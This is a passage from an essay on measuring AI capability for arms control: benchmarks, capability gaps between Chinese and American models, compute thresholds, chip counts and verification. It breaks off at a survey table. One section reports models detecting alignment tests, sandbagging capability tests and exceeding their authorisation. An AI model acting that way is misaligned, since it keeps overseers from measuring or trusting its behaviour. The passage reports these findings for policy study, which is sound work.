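A treaty would also change developers' incentives. They now compete for high scores because these attract customers. If governments restricted every model that scored above 60 per cent, developers would want low scores, which are very easy to produce. Astra, run at low effort in the standard harness, would have scored well below that limit. The Soviet Union could not have made a missile silo look smaller by choosing a different camera.

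### Saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, at which point it stops being informative. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51 per cent. Two newer models scored lower that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI was calling the test saturated.

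In the spring, the benchmark was too hard to separate the frontier models, and by the autumn, in the adapted harness, it was too easy. Other benchmarks have also become too easy. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software. ARC Prize's previous benchmark also went from too hard to too easy, though more slowly. The winning score in its public competition was 24 per cent in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 91 per cent in 2026.

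ARC Prize expects to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Researchers can reasonably replace a test, but this is awkward for diplomats who need a stable measure to negotiate over. Negotiators took more than four years to turn the Vladivostok limits of 1974 into the signed text of SALT II, and they could still count silos the same way when they finished. An agreement that set a limit on ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026 would have needed a new test before the end of the year.

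### Leaked questions

A model can also score well because it was trained on the questions. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's tasks and answers. They can remove exact copies, but it is much harder to remove discussions of the tasks, close imitations and practice material in the same style.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes a related problem it calls "knowledge-dependent overfitting". The tasks in the earlier ARC tests are grids of numbers that stand for colours, and one Google model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. This suggests that the model had met this kind of puzzle before, although the test was designed to measure how models handle unfamiliar problems. It doesn't prove that the model had memorised any answer.

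Private tests reduce leakage, and they seem to make a large difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Leakage could explain the difference. Developers may also practise more on the kinds of task that are public, or the private tests may happen to cover things at which open models are weaker.

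An AI capability test remains valid only while developers don't have the questions, but a government has little reason to trust a secret test that its rival wrote and marked. If the United States showed China the questions so that China could check their fairness, Chinese developers could train on them, and vice versa. A neutral body could hold the questions, but the two governments would have to trust it with their best models or let it test them through an interface the developer controls. Satellite photography avoided this problem because the Soviet Union could not hide a silo even if it knew exactly what the United States was looking for.

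### What a score says about harm

Even if testers solved all of these problems and measured puzzle-solving perfectly, they would learn little about how dangerous the model was. ARC Prize does not propose using its games to measure danger. It writes that the games have a tightly bounded scope, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence.

Cybersecurity tests come closer to measuring danger, since a model that can attack software in a test can probably attack some software outside it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an example from October 2026 in its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*. The Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases before the fixes had been sent to users. GLM 5.3 was some way behind the best closed models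 at the time, but the harm it could do depended less on that gap than on how quickly Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could get its fixes to users.

In the terms used for nuclear weapons, a capability score mostly measures the stock. The effect also depends on who has access and how well others defend themselves, and the likelihood depends on what people, or the model, try to do. After Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests, people could estimate fairly definitely from a warhead's yield how large an area it would destroy, but no comparable formula converts a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench into a number of disabled hospitals or stolen dollars.

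### Time horizons

Because single tests wear out, researchers have tried to combine many tasks into measures that last longer. METR, an American evaluation group, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects software tasks of very different lengths and records how long skilled people take over each one. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If *h* is that horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

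1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A comment under the LessWrong analysis quotes METR's result for a Chinese model, Kimi K2, as 58 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points imply that *k* is about 1.03. The curve then gives Kimi K2 a 32 per cent chance on a task that takes a person two hours, and about 10 per cent on one that takes eight. Kimi K2 failed at a fifth of tasks that took a person 15 minutes, so saying that it "can do one-hour tasks" may mislead people into thinking it reliably finishes anything under an hour.

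Time horizons are attractive because everybody understands hours and the scale has no maximum, but a given set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. In December 2025 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit was so high because METR had too few long tasks for the model to fail at. It is about 11 times the lower limit, a difference of roughly three and a half doublings. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months in earlier years, and at that rate the interval covers about two years of progress.

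Comparisons between models are more reliable than the measured horizon of any one model, because all the models face the same tasks and an unusually easy set inflates every horizon in much the same way. But nearly all the tasks are software tasks with a clear way to check the answer, and a model's horizon on messier work could be much shorter.

### Capability indices

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many benchmarks. Averaging them would be misleading, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and a score of 60 per cent means more on a hard one. Epoch instead borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and it looks for the values that best fit all the published scores, using a formula of roughly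 this form:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On an invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and steepness 0.1, a model with capability 150 would score 50 per cent and one with capability 158 would score 69 per cent. On a benchmark with the same steepness but difficulty 120, they would score 95 and 98 per cent. The eight-point difference in capability is clear on the harder benchmark but barely visible on the easier one, which is saturated because both models score close to the maximum. The index can keep rising after old benchmarks saturate, as long as people keep writing harder ones that overlap with them.

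In late 2026 the indices differed on which model was best. Epoch's index scored Astra and Fable equally. Mowshowitz reports that the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis put Fable ahead at its maximum effort setting, but at the next setting down the leading models were tied at 62. Probably either nobody could tell which of the two was more capable overall, or the question had no single answer.

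Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of eight points, or about four months, since January. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, gives the 90 per cent interval as 7 to 11 points. If eight points corresponds to four months, that interval runs from about three and a half to five and a half months. It covers only statistical error, and not the effect of any leaked questions or of any capability that the benchmarks don't measure.

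### How far apart the rivals are

Many people treat the gap between open-weight and closed models as the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Estimates of the gap vary a good deal.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined only cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months.

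| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general scores | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, capabilities index | about 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6–7 |
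| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The range from three to ten months is proportionally about as wide as the range of American forecasts of Soviet launchers in 1960. Much of the spread comes from comparing different things at different times, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. For example, a developer might be three months behind in general ability and seven months behind in hacking.

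Even when the scores are fixed, someone has to decide which older model a new one has caught up with. In a comment on the LessWrong analysis, a reader asks how to place DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, on one benchmark. It is five months behind if compared with three American models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind if compared with two slightly earlier ones. The analyst agrees with both figures and says some of the thresholds may be judgement calls.

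A gap measured in months can also look very different from one measured in points. In October 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from its lighter line of models, scored 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while Astra scored 100 per cent. But OpenAI's best score on that test in July had been 7.8 per cent, so on that comparison DeepSeek was only a little over three months behind. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three tests, the gap between V4.1 Flash and Astra was four points.

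Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks benchmarks overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. In a mid-2026 piece summarised by 4o4-ai, he writes that open-model developers keep pace very well on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. He is also surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their developers' much greater computing power. He objects in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) to the claim that China is certain to catch up, which he thinks spreads because it is simple.

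In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on almost all of them and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. The commerce secretary presented the results as evidence of American dominance, and this is unlikely to have made them more persuasive in Beijing. But in a technical report that December, DeepSeek conceded that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models, and attributed this to using less training compute. The American government and a Chinese developer therefore agreed on who was ahead, at least in some respects.

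All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Companies test a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and may keep their best one for internal research. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the gap between released models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models that are better than their open-weight ones.

An error of a few months could matter a great deal to a government considering restraint. Suppose American officials are thinking about a six-month pause while China continues. If the true American lead is ten months, they would still be ahead at the end of the pause, but if it is three months, they would have fallen behind. Both figures are within the published range. The officials could reasonably assume three, much as American planners assumed the worst about Soviet missiles. Chinese officials might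 overestimate how far behind they are and refuse to stop until they have caught up.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested because the scenario is too tidy, contains an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, or resembles published descriptions of earlier tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported testing a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends.

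This weakens the inference from a test to ordinary use, because a model may behave very differently when it suspects it is being tested. For example, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios, testers will see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of cases (4 per cent × 50 per cent), although the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 50 per cent.

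The calculation shows only what is possible. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, and it may mention the possibility without believing it. However, the 96 per cent figure counts only cases where testers could see the model considering the possibility, so it might miss some.

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or better at noticing this sort of test, and the score alone doesn't show which. Mowshowitz finds that the later GPT-6.2 Astra often strays from what the user wanted, and calls it "pretty misaligned", even though it scored four times as high as any earlier model on one set of alignment tasks.

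Models can also sandbag capability tests, which means deliberately doing worse than they can. A score therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, so it doesn't give a worried rival the upper limit it wants to know. Measuring a Soviet missile during a test did not change how it flew, though missile tests were still imperfect guides to wartime accuracy.

### Where the tests agree

The best defence of benchmarks is that a model that does well on one hard test usually does well on others. An index like Epoch's could hardly work otherwise. ARC Prize's results for the second half of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well, even though its table mixes harnesses. Every model that scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 had also scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Of the models that scored below 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and also took ARC-AGI-3, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored more than about 10 per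 cent on the newer test.

Tests run by different groups also show similar trends over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on more than 30 models, describes an extraordinary pace of development. The British government says in a factsheet that the report is meant to "promote a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". Few, if any, serious testers would say that frontier models stood still in 2026, or that the best Chinese open-weight models were ahead of the best American closed ones.

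AI measures agree better on who leads than the nuclear measures of 1978 did, since almost every published AI benchmark puts American models first. Rivals could probably agree on the direction of progress, and roughly on who leads, without a treaty or inspectors. Premise 4 is too strong if it rules this out.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks may be weaker evidence of capability than it looks. Developers train for the same kinds of task, so scores on different benchmarks can rise together without an equal rise in usefulness, and a harness that handicaps a model on one test may handicap it on others. These effects can't explain all of the agreement, since models have also proved new theorems and written working attacks on real software.

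The correlation between test results doesn't help in judging danger, because all the tests could give consistent results on how capable a model is without measuring what it would do with the capability. The superpowers were in nearly the opposite position, arguing for years about which arsenal was stronger while having little doubt about what either one would do to a city.

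## Computing power as a countable substitute

If premise 4 is wrong anywhere, it is probably wrong about computing power, which is the closest thing in AI to a count of launchers. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, house, power and cool, whereas a benchmark score depends on the harness used to run the test.

### What outsiders can see

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and figures on chip supply. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this capacity is 7 per cent of that of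 the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A private research group can therefore estimate the size of a rival's data centre from abroad, roughly as CORONA let the CIA do with missile sites. But the cooling equipment only indicates how much computing the chips could do, while most proposals for restraint concern how developers use them.

### Thresholds and how to calculate them

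A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which a training run becomes subject to a rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with present methods. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22.

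These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and none marks a point at which training is known to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens, which are the fragments of text it learns from. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total. That takes two operations per parameter. Training also requires a pass backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because the chips have to trace the error back to each layer's inputs and also to its parameters. That adds four operations, for a total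 of six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the European threshold and more than three times the limit in the draft treaty. The same formula applies to the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation. DeepSeek reports training both on more than 32 trillion tokens.

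| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU line | Multiple of draft treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94% | 9.4 |

V4-Pro would cross the European line at 34 trillion tokens. We can't tell from these figures whether it did, because "more than 32 trillion" could mean more than 34 trillion, and the formula leaves out the training DeepSeek did after this stage. DeepSeek is also unusually open about its models. An outsider who knew only V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters would get an estimate of its training compute more than thirty times too high.

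There is also a difference in kind from launchers. A silo stays where it is, while training compute is a total of operations that chips have already performed. At half of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. A data centre with 81,000 of them would pass the draft treaty's limit in about three and a half hours, and a satellite photograph taken the next day would look the same as one taken the day before. (Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because large clusters of them run less efficiently, but even at a tenth of peak speed it would be less than a day.)

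The draft treaty would put inspectors in data centres and prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

### How many chips China has

The Chinese government publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, which stood at 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). (A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.) China's machines in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, add up to less than one six-thousandth of that, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the ranking measures speed in more precise arithmetic, and measured that way the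 official figure would be about 8 to 16 times smaller. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking.

China's official total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, since an H100 performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic that CGTN specifies. China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports that the government's figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, or about 1.6 million H100s in the same format.

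In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count the same chips from outside. Legal imports (460,000 H100-equivalents), smuggled chips (452,000) and Chinese-made chips (904,000) add up to about 1.8 million inside China, surprisingly close to the official figure. Chinese companies rent another million or so abroad, which brings the total to 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million.

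Some of this agreement may be luck. Zakaria claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, and the components are less certain than the total suggests.

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose figures The Decoder reports, estimates Huawei's output from the capacity of Chinese factories and from a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the supply of memory, which it considers the real bottleneck, and its figure for 2025 is close to SemiAnalysis's. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that gives up to 1.6 million dies for the same year. Huawei's leading chips contain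 two dies each, so that might be enough for only 800,000 of them.

Smuggling is harder to count because smugglers hide it. Analysts at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and combined the sellers' claims with press reports. ChinaTalk extended this method to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its estimate on indictments and journalism about chips that left legitimate supply chains, and on reports of what dealers were selling in China. Its range is wide mainly because it assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the diversion. One criminal case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of sending Nvidia chips to China.

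To estimate how many chips China rents, ChinaTalk lists known data centres abroad and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* bases its lower bound on press reports and its upper bound on all the chips commercially available to rent.

| Quantity | Source | Method | Estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei output, 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Factory capacity and stockpiled dies | 805,000 chips |
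| Huawei output, 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory supply | 1.5 million chips |
| Huawei output, 2026 | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | People familiar with Huawei's plans | up to 1.6 million dies |
| Smuggled, 2024 only | CNAS | Listings and press reports | 140,000 chips (about 17,000–780,000) |
| Smuggled, to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | The CNAS method, extended | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000–1.3 million) |
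| Smuggled, to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Diversion and resale combined | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | ChinaTalk | Known sites plus an allowance | 1.03 million H100-equivalents (600,000–1.8 million) |
| Rented abroad | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Press reports; all rentable chips | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents |

Rented chips raise a problem of definition as well as evidence. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent made a legal $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A treaty could assign those chips to Japan based on their location or to China based on their user. Across all the chips China rents, that choice would determine whether more than a third of ChinaTalk's total counts as China's. Kissinger and Gromyko settled a similar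 argument about old submarines by defining which missiles counted.

American estimates should improve because a US rule on remote access, issued in November 2026, requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to close a gap in export controls, not as a step towards a shared count. The rule also gives Chinese companies a new reason to conceal what they rent.

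Even a perfect chip count would need a rate for converting different chips into a common unit. In ChinaTalk's figures, a Huawei 910C counts as 77 per cent of an H100, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who put it at 60 per cent. At the lower rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count fall from 499,000 H100-equivalents to 390,000. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026. Which end of the range applies depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

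These estimates are rough, but they compare quite well with those of 1960. ChinaTalk's range for China's total spans a factor of 2.7, while the American agencies' forecasts of Soviet launchers differed by a factor of more than three. In Epoch's customs data, about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips on Chinese soil. The Soviet Union wouldn't confirm its numbers, but China publishes a national total. The United States doesn't, because private companies own most American data centres and measure them differently. Two governments that wanted a common table of large data centres could probably produce one, though it would miss many smuggled and rented chips at first.

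### What a fixed limit buys

A limit on training compute gets looser every year as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a base model (one that has not yet had its final stages of training) that matched the base model of V4-Pro, then about five months old, in the company's own tests. V4-Pro uses 49 billion active parameters, and the newer model uses 8 or 16 billion, depending on the configuration. If DeepSeek had trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer model would have needed at most a third of the operations. However, it may have used more tokens, and the company attributes part of the gain to better training data.

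Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at today's efficiency to match a future run at a fixed limit of 10^24 if that trend continued.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
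|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

After three years, a training run that complies with the treaty could produce a model that today would be well under the European threshold or one that would exceed the old American one, and nobody could tell in advance which.

A treaty would probably slow this progress, since developers discover many improvements by running large experiments. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms and verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But the countable limit on computing power would then depend on research restrictions that inspectors can't verify by counting.

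Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which a count of operations leaves out. For example, China bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls. They add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to China's total because their arithmetic is slow, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models because of its high memory bandwidth.

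### Computation after training

A model's abilities can change even after its training compute is fixed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores varied widely with how much it reasoned before each move, and a threshold based on training compute would not account for the difference.

Computing power also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, which is a third of the operations needed to train on one. The operations that trained V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens could therefore generate 96 trillion. If the training took three months, the same chips could in principle run about 120,000 copies for the next three months, each writing 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. A limit on chips would restrict the number of copies, but a limit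 on training would not.

Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one to pass on some of its abilities, is a way around a threshold that takes less computation. Suppose V4-Pro generates a trillion tokens and a model with 10 billion active parameters trains on them. Generating the tokens takes about 1 × 10^23 operations and the training 6 × 10^22, or 1.6 × 10^23 in all. This is about a sixth of the draft treaty's limit and a sixtieth of what it took to train V4-Pro. The new model would be weaker than V4-Pro, perhaps much weaker outside the subjects the tokens covered. Strong models to distill would remain available, though, because the draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, some of which took far more than 10^24 operations to train.

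Treaty drafters would also have to decide which operations to count. DeepSeek trains specialist versions of V4 for different subjects and distils them into one model. A rule that covered only the final model would miss the operations used to train the specialists.

### Why governments chose compute

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy settled on compute largely because officials could count it. Researchers had found that language models improved predictably with more computation, which made it a convenient measure of how advanced a model was. Export-control officials already worked with numerical thresholds and shipments of hardware, so chips suited their procedures. Policymakers then came to assume that more computation also made models more dangerous. Executive Order 14110 cited biological weapons and cyberattacks as its reasons, but its rules applied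 above a set number of computing operations.

Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from small military systems. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a single Nvidia H200. No plausible compute threshold would cover these systems. They also think a threshold is politically fragile because it isn't tied to any defined harm. The Commerce Department issued a framework for AI exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. In December the government approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

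This is a strong objection to using compute as a general measure of military danger. It is weaker against a treaty on superintelligence, because the systems such a treaty is meant to prevent would, at least for now, need enormous training runs, and a targeting model on a drone won't escape human control. Gupta and Reddie would rather have governments test models directly for harmful capabilities, with benchmarks that change over time. That would measure danger better if it worked, but it would bring back the problems of leaked questions, deliberate underperformance and the choice of harness.

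### Monitoring that exposes secrets

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes a general explanation of why arms control is rare, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A government needs transparency to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the government could exploit in a war. The two sides can agree only if the access one needs to be reassured is no more than the other can allow without becoming less safe. For silos, the access needed was small, because a photograph from orbit showed the launcher and very little about how the missile worked.

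Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "dead zone" covers technologies that are widespread in the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. A technology with only one of these features is easier to monitor. States can check it from a distance if its military form is distinctive, and inspectors can look closely without learning much else if it has few civilian uses. Biotechnology has both features. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it is full of commercial secrets.

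Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. They are big and conspicuous, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency. Daley's view is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe's, but the two are compatible because Vaynman and Volpe assess AI as a whole, while Daley assesses only its most visible part.

Daley tests the idea on an agreement between the United States and China that sets no cap on training. The agreement would require each side to declare in advance any training run above a set size, and would prohibit undeclared ones. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. To check a run, the secretariat might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and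 what they are computing. A rival could learn from this which sites do national-security work, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Daley's main claim is that these difficulties make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. Software that can detect a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, which a rival can store until it has better software. Opponents of a nuclear test ban benefited from a similar doubt. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and the opponents emphasised the assumptions that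 made this look easiest.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can verify that inspectors receive only the compliance result. Researchers have managed something like this in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls the idea that it would work against a hostile state conjecture. New START provides a crude precedent, because its inspectors counted warheads that were hidden under covers. The covers worked because inspectors needed only a number, and the equivalent number for a training run is harder to isolate from everything else the chips are doing.

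Inspectors would also need to detect a training run before it finishes. They can insist on the removal of an extra warhead whenever they discover it, but a trained model could be copied to a thousand other machines before they report it. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous, because a large data centre could pass 10^24 operations quickly.

### Revising the threshold

Launchers were also an imperfect proxy for danger, but the treaties that counted them still limited real forces. On this view, it's unfair to demand that compute track danger closely when no nuclear measure did. The parties to a treaty can also update its numbers. Scher and colleagues expect thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and they require only a few governments to approve a change so that it can happen quickly.

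The reply is right about agreement, since both governments could accept a FLOP limit they knew was crude, and it would still slow down whoever was closest to it. The reply also shows that premise 4 requires more of AI measures than the nuclear treaties required of launchers.

But the launcher count became unreliable more slowly than a compute threshold does. Multiple warheads and better guidance took years to undermine it, and the improvements had to appear in flight tests that the other side could watch. Algorithms improve in private, perhaps threefold a year, and a government that proposed a lower threshold might have to reveal what its own researchers had discovered to justify it. Lower thresholds are also harder to verify. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a treaty that started with a limit of 10^24 operations would have to lower it to 10^22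 after about four and a half years just to prohibit the same models. Inspectors would then have to look for training runs that sixteen H100s can finish in a week.

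## Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

Counting chips can show a government how much AI its rival could train, but not how likely that AI is to cause a disaster. People mostly estimate that risk by asking experts, whose answers range from almost zero to 99 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by the researcher Severin Field, attributes the low figure to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the high one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

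The lack of an agreed probability of AI catastrophe can't by itself explain why AI should be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war also differ by a factor of more than 100, and the superpowers signed treaties anyway. Premise 4 does look strongest here, since no two governments could treat these expert estimates as a common measure.

### Surveys of AI researchers

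The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in the first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and each one who reached the questions on extinction got one of three versions. The table gives their answers, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). "Disaster" means human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

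| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
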